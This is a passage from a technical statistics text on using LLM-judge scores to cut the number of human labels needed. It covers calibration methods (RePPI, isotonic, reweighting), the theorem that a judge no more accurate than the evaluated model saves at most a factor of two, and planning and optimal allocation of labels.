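Recalibrated PPI, or RePPI, the method of Ji and colleagues, estimates E[Y | S] with a flexible regression method such as a random forest or a neural network. Such methods can follow the labelled outcomes so closely that their errors on those items are misleadingly small. The procedure therefore uses cross-fitting. For a mean, it works like this:

1. Split the labelled items at random into three equal parts.
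2. Fit a function g that predicts Y from S on one part.
3. On a different part, compute the coefficient b̂ = Cov(Y, g(S))/Var(g(S)).
4. On that same part, take the average label and add (1 − π)b̂ times the average of g among the unlabelled items minus its average among the labelled items in this part.
5. Rotate the parts and average the three estimates.

The remaining part supplies a preliminary estimate of the target. More complicated targets, such as regression coefficients, need this estimate, but for a mean it only shifts g by a constant. The factor 1 − π refers to the full labelled sample because the three estimates share the same unlabelled items and the aim is to minimise the variance of their average.

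Step 3 protects against a poor fit. If g is close to E[Y | S], b̂ is close to 1, but if g is unrelated to the outcome, b̂ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the average label. Ji and colleagues prove that, as long as g converges to a fixed function, the large-sample variance is no higher than with labels alone. If that function is E[Y | S], the estimator reaches the score-only bound.

The researchers tested the method on reviews of 10,000 American wines. Tasters had rated the wines from 80 to 100, and GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, rated the text of each review from 1 to 5. The target was the coefficient of price in a regression of the tasters' ratings, rather than a mean. In 100 random splits, the researchers revealed 10% to 30% of the tasters' ratings and compared how many each method needed for a given interval width.

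| Width of the 95% interval | Labels alone | PPI++ | RePPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2,744 | 2,625 | 2,163 |
| 0.35 | 2,457 | 2,389 | 1,875 |
| 0.37 | 2,151 | 2,110 | 1,725 |
| 0.39 | 1,902 | 1,856 | 1,529 |

RePPI needed 18% to 22% fewer labels than PPI++, which had reduced the number needed by only 2% to 4%. Part of RePPI's gain may come from variables such as price, which its regression can use alongside the model's rating, rather than from a curved relation between the two ratings. PPI++ only rescales the rating's contribution. In two further applications, to chest X-rays and online comments, RePPI needed 4% to 6% fewer labels than PPI++.

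### Isotonic calibration

Isotonic calibration assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that the average outcome never falls as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing function of the score that has the smallest squared error on the labelled items. It has no tuning parameters, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes the fit exactly.

Suppose people grade eight answers out of 10, and the answers have judge scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. In order of score, the grades are 1, 4, 5, 0, 6, 8, 7 and 9. The algorithm goes through them from left to right:

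- The grades 1, 4 and 5 are in order, so they stay as they are.
- The next grade, 0, is below 5. Pooling the two gives an average of 2.5.
- That average is below the previous grade, 4, so the pool grows to include it. The average of 4, 5 and 0 is 3, which is above 1, and the pooling stops.
- The grades 6 and 8 are in order. The 7 is below 8, so these two become 7.5.
- The final 9 is in order.

| Judge's score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
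|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Calibrated score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9 |

The procedure resembles histogram binning, except that the data determine where the groups begin and end. Van der Laan and van der Laan interpolate between the labelled scores, so an answer with a score of 45 gets a calibrated score of 4.5. They assign 1 to scores below 10 and 9 to scores above 80.

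Suppose there are also twelve ungraded answers, with scores of 5, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Their calibrated scores add up to 51.5, and those of the graded answers add up to 40. The estimate is 91.5/20, or about 4.58, which is lower than the average human grade of 5 because the ungraded answers have lower scores on average than the graded ones. The estimate needs no separate correction for errors, because each pool's calibrated score is the average of its own grades and the errors cancel within the pool. A straight line fitted to the same eight grades gives 4.59.

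Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that this estimator has the smallest large-sample variance that any non-decreasing transformation of the score can achieve. Its large-sample variance is therefore no larger than that of using the labels alone, PPI, or AIPW with the original score. The same is true for linear calibration and its large-sample equivalent, unrestricted PPI++, whenever the best slope is not negative. If E[Y | S] never falls as the score rises, the estimator reaches the score-only bound. The proof requires E[Y | S] to be bounded and extreme outcomes to be rare. It does not require cross-fitting, because non-decreasing functions of a single score are too restricted to overfit seriously in large samples.

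Where the true mean label falls as the rating rises, isotonic calibration fits a constant instead. If the three ratings had mean labels of 2, 1 and 9, it would assign 1.5 to both lower ratings. A small reversal like this adds little variance. With 10% of items labelled, the variance would be 0.18 of that from labels alone, compared with 0.17 at the bound and 0.46 for the best straight-line fit.

If the average outcome falls throughout as the score rises, isotonic calibration has no benefit unless the analyst reverses the score first. If the average outcome rises and then falls, reversing the score doesn't help, and separate means or a flexible regression are more suitable.

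### Calibrating weights instead of predictions

Two other methods reweight the labelled items and leave the scores unchanged. In *Empirical Likelihood Meets Prediction-Powered Inference*, Wang, Wen and Zou (2025) choose weights that add up to 1 and have the largest possible product, which keeps them as equal as the constraints allow. The constraints require the weighted average of each chosen function of the score over the labelled items to equal its ordinary average over all items. The estimate of a mean is the weighted average of the labels.

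The analyst chooses which functions of the score to balance instead of choosing a regression curve. If the analyst balances only the score itself, the large-sample variance equals that of the best linear correction. Balancing the share of each rating gives exactly the estimator with a separate mean for each rating. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is never worse than labels alone in large samples, and that it reaches the score-only bound if some linear combination of the chosen functions equals E[Y | S] up to a constant. The method needs no tuning coefficient, and an analyst can use the same weights to estimate a median or a whole distribution.

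MEC, Lee and Kim's method, starts from equal weights and changes them as little as possible, using a distance measure the analyst chooses, so that they reproduce the population size and the total of the population's predictions. With a quadratic distance, MEC is equivalent to the linear correction, and other distances give nearly the same result in large samples. MEC therefore corrects predictions that have the wrong scale or a constant error, but not predictions whose relationship to the label is curved. Lee and Kim suggest also balancing the square and cube of the prediction to handle moderate curvature, but they warn that extra constraints can make the weights less stable.

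### How much the curve gained in practice

The example with means of 1, 2 and 9 was designed to have a strong bend. Van der Laan and van der Laan tested whether the same advantage appears with more ordinary scores, using a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes and a score that distorted the true probability but preserved its order, apart from ties. With 400 labelled and 6,400 unlabelled items, the linear, isotonic and smooth increasing calibrations had typical errors of 0.0164 to 0.0166 over 500 repetitions, compared with 0.0172 for PPI and 0.0175 for AIPW with the original score. An estimate from the labels alone would have had a standard error of 0.025, so most of the improvement was available without calibration, and the isotonic and smooth calibrations did almost no better than the linear one.

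A second simulation compared versions of RePPI with the simpler methods in 14 settings, which combined between 20 and 1,200 labels with two degrees of distortion. Each setting was repeated 1,000 times. The official, restricted version of PPI++ had a lower error than random-forest RePPI in 13 settings and neural-network RePPI in nine. Neither version of RePPI beat smooth increasing calibration in any setting. The comparison favours methods that assume an increasing curve, because the true relation was increasing. RePPI makes no such assumption, and this implementation fitted each curve on only a third of the labels. Ji and colleagues note that analysts can divide the labels into more parts so that each fit uses most of the labels.

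Van der Laan and van der Laan also used three datasets with known outcomes, hid most of the labels and repeated this 500 times for each sample size. The table shows the variance of PPI divided by that of each calibrated estimator, so figures above 1 mean that calibration reduced the variance.

| Dataset | Labels | Linear | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Census income | 1,000 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
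| Galaxies | 50 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Galaxies | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Forest cover | 500 | 1.19 | 1.22 |

PPI did best on the galaxy images, where the original predictions were already good. In the forest data, nearly a third of the items had labels, so PPI lost precision by leaving their predictions out of its average. Isotonic calibration was slightly better than linear calibration with the larger census and forest samples, and worse in the other three rows. PPI++ with an unrestricted coefficient was almost identical to linear calibration across all 30 combinations of dataset and sample size, and had a smaller error than the restricted official version in 29 of them. Removing the restriction accounted for much of the improvement over the official version.

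The evaluations of language models gave a similar result. The researchers used 200 random splits and estimated human preferences in one task and, in the other, how often the first of two answers was the correct one. These are the average reductions in variance compared with the labels alone:

| Task | Labels | Linear | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 100 | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| Correctness | 400 | 10.5% | 8.9% |
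| Human preference | 100 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Human preference | 400 | 2.8% | 2.6% |

Linear calibration removed PPI's very large errors, and nonlinear calibration gave no further improvement. With 400 labels, the ranking of eight models had an average correlation with the true ranking of 0.94 under linear calibration and 0.58 under PPI. Using the labels alone also gave 0.94, so these evaluators contributed little to the ranking even after calibration.

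### Why a line is often the better choice

A curve can recover at most the difference between η² and r², but it requires estimating more from the same labels. A line requires one slope, while a curve over five ratings requires five means, and judges often have ratings they seldom use. If a judge gives the lowest rating to 2% of answers, a random sample of 100 labels contains two such answers on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. With so few labels, the mean for that rating is very imprecise, and with none it can't be computed.

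The large-sample theory also needs more labels to become accurate for an isotonic curve than for a fitted slope. The theory neglects part of each estimator's error. By the rate that van der Laan and van der Laan prove, halving that part relative to the standard error can take 64 times as many labels for the isotonic estimator, while for a fitted slope it typically takes four times as many. In their second simulation, nominal 95% isotonic intervals based on 20 labels contained the true value only 81% to 87% of the time.

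With few labels, it therefore makes sense to start with a line and switch to a curve only if the data show a clear bend. When the means are 1, 2 and 9, the bend is large enough to make fitting three separate means worthwhile even with a few dozen labels. In less obvious cases, the analyst can compare methods by their estimated variance on labels left out of the fit. Van der Laan and van der Laan automated this choice among the original score, a line, a smooth increasing curve and an isotonic fit. The selected method usually did about as well as the best fixed one.

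### What no transformation can recover

No transformation of the scores can separate items with the same score, so any gap between the score-only and full-feature bounds remains, however many labels the analyst has.

Suppose that, in the three-rating example with m = 9, half the items at each rating concern law and half concern cooking. At every rating, the labels of the legal items average 0.8 above the mean label for that rating, and those of the cooking items average 0.8 below it. Topic then explains 0.64 of the within-rating variance of 1. Neither r² nor η² changes, and the best transformation of the rating still gives 200 labels the precision of 1,206. Using topic as well lowers the relative variance from 0.166 to 0.124, which gives the 200 labels the precision of 1,617.

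Topic is a single recorded feature here, and its effect is the same at every rating, so the analyst can simply add it to a regression that already has a separate mean for each rating. Van der Laan and van der Laan describe a linear version of this adjustment for cases with enough labels.

The full text of an answer is much harder to use, so Ji and colleagues use such data only through the model's prediction. They acknowledge that this may discard information in the model's other outputs, such as its stated uncertainty, its internal representation of the text or several separate predictions. Each is an additional feature that can distinguish items with the same score.

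## How prediction quality limits the saving in labels

The sample efficiency factor, the variance with labels alone divided by the variance with predictions, is the number by which predictions multiply the effective count of labels. For the tuned linear correction, it is

1 / (1 − (1 − π) r²).

At the score-only bound, η² replaces r².

| Correlation r | r² | Half of items labelled | 10% labelled | Many unlabelled items |
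|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.68 | 3.69 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | no limit |

Even a correlation of 0.7 slightly less than doubles the effective number of labels, and it narrows a confidence interval by at most 29%. Most of the gain comes at very high correlations. A perfect score can't multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1/π, or M/n, because the estimate can't be more precise than one from labelling every item.

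### Model error and irreducible variation

A score can fall short of a perfect correlation for two reasons. The model may predict the conditional mean μ(X) badly, or outcomes may vary among items with the same features. Since S is a function of X, its covariance with Y equals its covariance with μ(X), and so

r² = Corr(μ(X), S)² × Var(μ(X))/Var(Y).

A better model can raise the first term, the squared correlation between the score and μ, to as much as 1, but it can't change the second, which is the share of the outcome's variance that the features explain. If the features explain 60% of the variance, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. A score whose correlation with μ is 0.9 then has an r² of 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486, which gives a factor of 1.95.

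Disagreement among human graders is a common source of irreducible variation. Suppose each item gets its label from one randomly chosen grader, and the target is the average grade such graders would give. The correlation between two graders' independent grades of the same item then equals the share of the variance in grades that comes from differences between items. That share is the highest r² any judge can reach given only the information the graders have. For yes-or-no labels, Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, estimates the same share when the graders are interchangeable.

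The resulting ceilings vary widely between tasks. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites a survey that found κ between 0.3 and 0.6 when people evaluated generated text on subjective criteria, which implies ceilings of about 1.4 to 2.5. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses with an average correlation of 0.967. The ceiling there is about 30, so something other than disagreement among people limited the judges.

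AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled web-browsing attempts by AI agents, is an intermediate case. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, reports a κ of 0.78 on the 84 test attempts that two experts labelled. The ceiling on the label-saving factor is therefore about 4.5, but the automatic evaluators averaged only 1.64. Most of the shortfall came from the evaluators, and better ones could remove it.

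Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, estimated the two limits separately. On their tasks, a perfect automatic metric would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of only about 3, because the variation among graders would remain. Noiseless human judgments combined with the metrics available then would give a factor of about 1.5. If both figures held for one task, r² would be 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and the actual factor would be about 1.3.

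Changing how people grade can reduce irreducible variation. Chaganty and colleagues found that measuring how much editing a sentence needed, instead of asking for a rating, cut the variance between graders to a third. On a task with a ceiling of 3, that cut would raise the ceiling to 7 if the variation between items stayed the same. But the amount of editing is a different outcome from a rating, so this change helps only if the analyst wants to estimate the average amount of editing.

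Grading the same items repeatedly is less useful than grading new ones. Suppose an analyst can collect G grades and gives each labelled item k of them. With many unlabelled items, the variance of the estimate is (k × model error + grader noise)/G, where model error and grader noise are both variances. It is smallest at k = 1, when every grade goes to a different item.

What counts as irreducible also depends on the information the judge is given. Li used judges on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents repair real software and automated tests decide whether the repair works. The judges weren't given the tests. A separate model that was given them disputed the test results for 41 of 175 failed repairs that most judges had accepted. For 18 of the 41, it flagged that the tests might require something more specific than the bug report did. A judge can't reliably predict such a failure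 from the report and the repair alone, but could if it were also given the tests.

### A judge no more accurate than the evaluated model

New models are often better than the models available to judge them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the judge's verdicts can then reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 2, however many it gives.

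In their setting, Y is 1 if the evaluated model answers a question correctly, and θ is the model's accuracy. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict S on each answer, with sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀. Its agreement rate is the share of answers on which its verdict is right:

A = P(S = Y) = θq₁ + (1 − θ)q₀.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge accepts the model's answer if it matches the judge's own. The agreement rate A is then the judge's accuracy on the questions, so Dorner and colleagues use A ≤ θ to represent a judge that is no more accurate than the evaluated model. They prove that if 0.5 ≤ A ≤ θ, then r² ≤ 0.5.

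The paper proves this by writing r² as a function of the accuracy and error rates and checking every possible maximum with calculus. A short proof also follows from the conditional variance. The agreement rate A and the model's accuracy θ both count the correct answers that the judge accepts. A also includes the wrong answers that the judge rejects, while θ includes the correct answers that it rejects. So A ≤ θ means that at least half of the rejected answers are correct.

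At least half of the accepted answers are correct as well, because the judge is right at least as often as it is wrong overall, and its rejections can't account for this.

Now let y be the share of correct answers in either group. The variance of the outcome in that group is y(1 − y), and since y is at least 1/2, this is at least (1 − y)/2. Averaging over the two groups gives

E[Var(Y | S)] ≥ (1 − θ)/2.

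For a yes-or-no verdict, r² equals η², so dividing by Var(Y) = θ(1 − θ) gives 1 − r² ≥ 1/(2θ). The factor is therefore at most 2θ, which is below 2 for any model that makes mistakes.

A judge that catches every failure can reach this limit. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right. The judge accepts 80 answers, all correct, and rejects 20, of which 10 are correct and 10 wrong. It agrees with the truth on 90 answers, exactly the model's accuracy. Here y is 1 among accepted answers and 1/2 among rejected ones, the two values at which the inequality becomes an equality. In general, this judge has q₀ = 1 and q₁ = (2θ − 1)/θ, which gives

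r² = (2θ − 1)/(2θ) and a factor of 2θ.

The factor is 1.8 at 90% accuracy and 1.98 at 99%. Dorner and colleagues obtain the same expression for r² in the last case of their proof. It approaches 0.5 as the accuracy approaches 1, so no bound below 2 holds for all models.

Other judges that meet the condition do much worse. If there are two possible answers and the evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right, then whenever the model is wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer. The judge therefore accepts all of the model's wrong answers and rejects only correct ones. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor in this case is at most 1.125.

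They also prove that no unbiased estimator based only on these labels and verdicts has lower variance than PPI++ with its best coefficient. So no other unbiased estimator can exceed the limit of 2 with the same data.

### Scores instead of verdicts

A judge that outputs a probability gives more information than one that outputs only yes or no, and Dorner and colleagues prove a weaker version of the theorem for such scores. The analyst first calibrates the score S by replacing it with E[Y | S]. The soft agreement is the average probability that the calibrated score assigns to the actual outcome. For example, a score of 0.8 contributes 0.8 if the answer is correct and 0.2 if it is wrong. The soft agreement equals 1 − 2E[Var(Y | S)], so requiring it to be at most θ gives the same inequality as before, and the factor is again at most 2.

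The theorem is weaker because it covers only PPI++, not every unbiased estimator. This matters little in large samples. The inequality limits η² as well as r², so no function of the score can give a factor above 2 under the same condition.

If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the evaluated model, with ε below 1, the upper limit on the factor by which it reduces the labels needed rises to 2/ε. This holds for yes-or-no verdicts, and for continuous scores if errors are measured by the soft error rate, which is one minus the soft agreement.

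### Factors measured in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factors for models that were current in 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they treated one model's answers as the answer key for another. With yes-or-no verdicts, many factors were far below 2, and the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It stayed below 2 when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model.

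On MT-Bench, where experts had compared the answers of six chatbots, GPT-4's judgments reduced the number of labels needed by a factor close to 2 for some models, but never by more than 2. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the factor stayed below 2 even when the strongest model in the comparison judged the weakest.

Using probabilities instead of verdicts consistently helped. With probabilities, the factor was slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate. The factor stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

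Judges have improved greatly since then, but Li's measurements from September 2026 are no higher on agent tasks. Li used GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol as judges on SWE-bench, and added Claude Opus 5.5 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. For AgentRewardBench, Li used 15 evaluators released with the benchmark. The figures assume many unlabelled items and are averages over judges and agents.

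| Benchmark | Factor for one agent's success rate | Factor for the difference between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| τ-bench, airline | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| τ-bench, retail | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| AgentRewardBench | 1.64 | 1.30 |

The SWE-bench judges accepted most successful repairs but also many failed ones. Across 35 agents, the median share of failed repairs accepted was 40% for GPT-6 Sol and about 66% for the other two judges. On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of successful conversations, partly because it enforced a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The benchmark's reward checked only the final state of the database. This is model error as the term is used here, because a judge with instructions that matched the reward could avoid it.

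Judging a repair without running it is difficult, so these low factors don't mean that current judges are poor at every task. The factors would be higher where checking an answer is easy.

### Why a high agreement rate can go with almost no saving

A judge's agreement rate with people is a poor guide to the factor by which it reduces the number of labels needed, because the rate depends heavily on how common failures are. Researchers often use this rate to justify a judge.

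| Model's accuracy | Judge | Agreement | r² | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Accepts a random 95% of answers | 90.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | Catches 1 in 5 failures, rejects 1 in 95 correct answers | 95% | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 50% | Right on 80% of correct and 80% of wrong answers | 80% | 0.36 | 1.56 |

The first judge doesn't look at the answers, so its verdicts contain no information about which ones are correct. It still agrees with people on nine answers in ten, because nearly all answers are correct and it accepts nearly all of them. Its acceptance rate equals the model's accuracy, so it has no bias on average, but the analyst couldn't know that without labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge exists for any agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

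Youden's index, J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, is more informative because it gives failures the same weight as successes. Dorner and colleagues show that

4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ r² ≤ |J|,

and in their experiments the true value was much closer to the lower limit. When θ is near 0 or 1, the lower limit is small even for a good J.

Uncorrected verdicts can mislead even when agreement is high. A judge with 95% agreement can overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five, so a gap of less than ten points between them may appear reversed. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that ran significance tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

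Arawjo recommends using a judge only if r² is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. With many unlabelled items, these values reduce the number of labels needed by factors of 1.67 and 1.25. The large-sample theory has no such threshold, since any correlation reduces the variance, but a small gain may not justify estimating a coefficient from a few dozen labels.

A score can also rank items well but save almost no labels. Chen and colleagues, in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, used skin images to estimate the prevalence of melanoma, which was 1.8%. Their best image model scored a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen harmless lesion 83% of the time. But its r² was below 0.05, because most high-scoring lesions were still harmless. The model reduced the number of biopsies needed from 1,334 to 1,296.

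### Planning the number of labels

Chen and colleagues turned the variance formula into a method for planning a study. The analyst chooses the smallest difference Δ that the study should detect, and the probability of detecting it, called the power. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the standard error must be at most Δ/2.8. If n₀ is the number of labels that would achieve this without predictions, the number needed with N unlabelled items satisfies

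n = n₀ (1 − r² N/(N + n)).

Since n appears on both sides, this is a quadratic equation, with the solution

n = [ n₀ − N + √((n₀ − N)² + 4n₀N(1 − r²)) ] / 2.

When N is much larger than n, the solution is close to n₀(1 − r²). This gives the paper's rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of labels required by a fraction of about r².

One of the paper's examples estimates average systolic blood pressure from a US health survey. A study without predictions needs 187 measurements to detect a difference of 4 mmHg with 80% power. The plans below also use predictions for 2,000 unmeasured people.

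| Prediction model | r² | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 187 |
| Linear, age only | 0.22 | 149 |
| Linear, with sex, race, body mass index and waist size added | 0.24 | 144 |
| Random forest on the same five features | 0.26 | 142 |

For the age model, the rule of thumb gives 187 × 0.78 = 146, three fewer than the exact formula does. Chen and colleagues drew repeated samples from people they had set aside and found power between 0.81 and 0.84 for the age model and the random forest, and 0.85 for the larger linear model.

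In the table, moving from one feature to five, and then to a flexible model, saved only seven more measurements. Most of the remaining variation in blood pressure probably can't be predicted from these features, so a planner would gain more from a new kind of information, such as an earlier reading, than from a better algorithm.

The rule of thumb fails when unlabelled items are scarce. In another example, Chen and colleagues compared the shares of two types of pancreatic cell, with only 500 unlabelled cells. A study without predictions needed 785 labels. Using a random forest with an r² of 0.98 reduced this to 306, whereas the rule of thumb gives about 16. Even with perfect predictions, the study would need 285 labels, because the labelled and unlabelled cells together must number at least 785.

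*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives an equivalent formula from the AIPW estimator and uses it to show when more automatic ratings are worthwhile. Each entry below is the number of human ratings needed to match the precision of 100 human ratings used alone.

| r² | 200 items in total | 400 items in total | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 25 | 20 |

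Extra unlabelled items help mainly when the judge is good, and the benefit of adding more falls quickly. In simulations with 50 labels, Chen and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at 10 to 20 unlabelled items per label.

The analyst needs an estimate of r² before the study, usually from a pilot sample. Published models often report a share of variance explained, calculated from their squared errors. This share can't exceed r², because a wrong scale or a constant error also lowers it, so planning with it is cautious. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) supports planning from the correlation. In its experiments, which used resampled human comparisons of language models, the saving predicted from the correlation almost perfectly matched the actual reduction in variance.

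Unless E[Y | S] is linear in S, a nonlinear correction can save more labels than the rule of thumb implies. For the three ratings with average outcomes of 1, 2 and 9, the rule gives about 220 labels in place of 1,000, but using a separate mean for each rating would reduce the number to about 73.

### What escapes the factor of two

The theorem about weak judges depends on several assumptions, and an analyst can often avoid one of them.

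A judge with reference answers or tools can be more accurate than the model it evaluates, in which case the limit of 2 no longer applies. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems, and a judge with an answer key is right on 98% of both the model's correct and incorrect solutions. The judge makes a tenth as many errors as the model, so the limit rises to 20, though the actual saving is a factor of about 8.5. The limit can also rise when a company evaluates a cheap model with a much stronger one.

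The theorem assumes that the estimator sees only the judge's verdict, so the saving can be larger when the estimator also uses other features. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. The judge is always right on the 60% of questions that concern simple facts, and on the rest it accepts half of the answers at random. Its overall agreement is 80%, so the theorem applies, and the verdict alone reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.36. An analyst who also records the kind of question can use the verdicts only for simple facts, where they are informative, and the factor rises to 2.5.

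Such clear divisions seem to be rare. Dorner and colleagues calculated a separate factor for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. No subject had a factor above 2 when GPT-4 judged Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, both stronger than itself, but six did when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

Additional judges are another source of features, but they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and that they were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they all agreed. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the verdicts of 32 models with the distribution of human labels on three language tasks. The panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per item, and an unlimited number of similar judges was projected to match only 2.4 to 4.0. These counts are not sample efficiency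 factors, but they show that additional judges soon add little information.

The theorem assumes that the target is one model's accuracy. In a comparison of two models on the same items, the outcome for each item is instead the difference between the models' results, and the score is the difference between the two verdicts. The saving in labels then depends on the correlation between these differences, which the theorem doesn't limit.

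Pairing can raise or lower the factor. Li derives a formula for a judge with the same error rates on both models, assuming that each verdict depends only on its own model's outcome, and that the variances are equal for the two models:

factor for the difference − 1 = (factor for one model − 1) × (1 − c) / (1 − d).

Here c is the correlation between the two models' outcomes on the same item, and d is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If the factor for one model is 1.8, c is 0.6 and d is 0.8, the factor for the difference is 2.6. The value of d could be this high if the judge's errors came mostly from confusing questions, because the same error would then affect both verdicts and cancel in the difference. If d is 0.2, the factor falls to 1.4.

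In Li's data, the factor fell on every benchmark. On SWE-bench, the outcomes of two versions of an agent had a correlation of about 0.6, and the judges' errors didn't cancel enough to offset that correlation. With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide without the judge, 14.2 with PPI++ and 19.8 with untuned PPI. Pairing is still worthwhile because using the same tasks for both versions reduces the variance of the comparison even without a judge.

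Selective labelling drops the assumption that every item is equally likely to be labelled, so the analyst can send more of the items with uncertain predictions to human graders.

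## Choosing which items to label

An analyst who sets the labelling probabilities can assign higher ones to items that the model predicts badly. The labelling probability π(x) affects the AIPW variance only through the term E[(Y − f(X))²/π(X)]. The goal is to minimize this term while keeping the average probability at a fixed value π̄, such as 0.1 for 1,000 labels among 10,000 items.

### The optimal labelling rule

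Let m(x) be the mean squared error of f among items with features x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(E[√m(X)])² ≤ E[m(X)/π(X)] × E[π(X)].

The last factor is π̄, so the term cannot fall below (E[√m(X)])²/π̄. It reaches that value when π(x) is proportional to √m(x), the root-mean-square residual at x:

π(x) = π̄ √m(x) / E[√m(X)].

Zrnic and Candès derive the same rule. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) identifies it as Neyman allocation, a classical result in survey sampling. If one group of items has four times the mean squared error of another, its items get only twice the labelling probability, because each extra label in a group reduces the variance by less than the one before. If the formula gives some items a probability above 1, the analyst labels all of them and divides the remaining budget among the others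 by the same rule.

When f is the conditional mean μ, the root-mean-square residual is σ(x), the standard deviation of Y among items with features x. The efficiency bound under the best labelling rule is then

Var(μ(X)) + (E[σ(X)])²/π̄.

Under uniform labelling, the second term is E[σ(X)²]/π̄. This exceeds its value under optimal labelling by Var(σ(X))/π̄, so the gain from optimal labelling depends on how much σ varies between items. If all items are equally hard to predict, uniform labelling is optimal.

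Suppose half of a company's 10,000 chatbot answers concern matters of taste, and the other half state simple facts. People accept 50% of the taste answers, so σ is 0.5, and 99% of the factual answers, so σ is about 0.1. With 1,000 labels, the rule gives probabilities of 0.167 for taste and 0.033 for facts, or about 833 and 167 labels. The residual term falls from 1.30 under uniform labelling to 0.90. Var(μ) adds 0.06 in both cases. Uniform labelling would need about 1,440 labels to match this precision.

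### Misleading uncertainty scores

The analyst doesn't know σ(x) and has to use an uncertainty score instead, usually one computed from the model's confidence. If the score is wrong about which group is harder, the two probabilities swap. The residual term then rises to 3.78, and the total variance is about twice the labelled mean's variance of 1.90 under uniform labelling. The estimate is still unbiased, but it relies on 167 labels, each with a weight of 30, for the group with nearly all the variation.

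The usual remedy is to mix in uniform sampling:

π_mixed(x) = (1 − τ) π(x) + τπ̄.

| Labelling rule | Probability, taste | Probability, facts | Residual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.30 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.90 |
| Optimal, half mixed (τ = 0.5) | 0.133 | 0.067 | 1.01 |
| Swapped | 0.033 | 0.167 | 3.78 |
| Swapped, half mixed (τ = 0.5) | 0.067 | 0.133 | 1.91 |

Mixing in equal parts keeps about 70% of the possible gain and removes about 75% of the possible loss. No probability falls below τπ̄, so the residual term is at most 1/τ times its value under uniform labelling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candes, 2025) uses ideas from robust optimisation to choose the mixture according to the quality of the uncertainty scores.

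Even an accurate model can produce a misleading score. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès use the score 2 min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. If p is correct and also serves as the prediction function, the optimal score is √(p(1 − p)). For the answers about taste and facts, the optimal score gives a ratio of about 5 to 1 between the labelling probabilities, while 2 min(p, 1 − p) gives 50 to 1. Without mixing, the 50-to-1 ratio raises the residual term to 1.90, which is worse than uniform labelling. Mixing equally with uniform labelling lowers it to 0.94, close to the optimum. The uniform component therefore also corrects for a score that understates the uncertainty of confident predictions.

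### Fitting the linear correction

Unequal probabilities also change the best linear correction. For a prediction function a + bS, the analyst now has to minimise

E[ ((1 − π(X))/π(X)) (Y − a − bS)² ].

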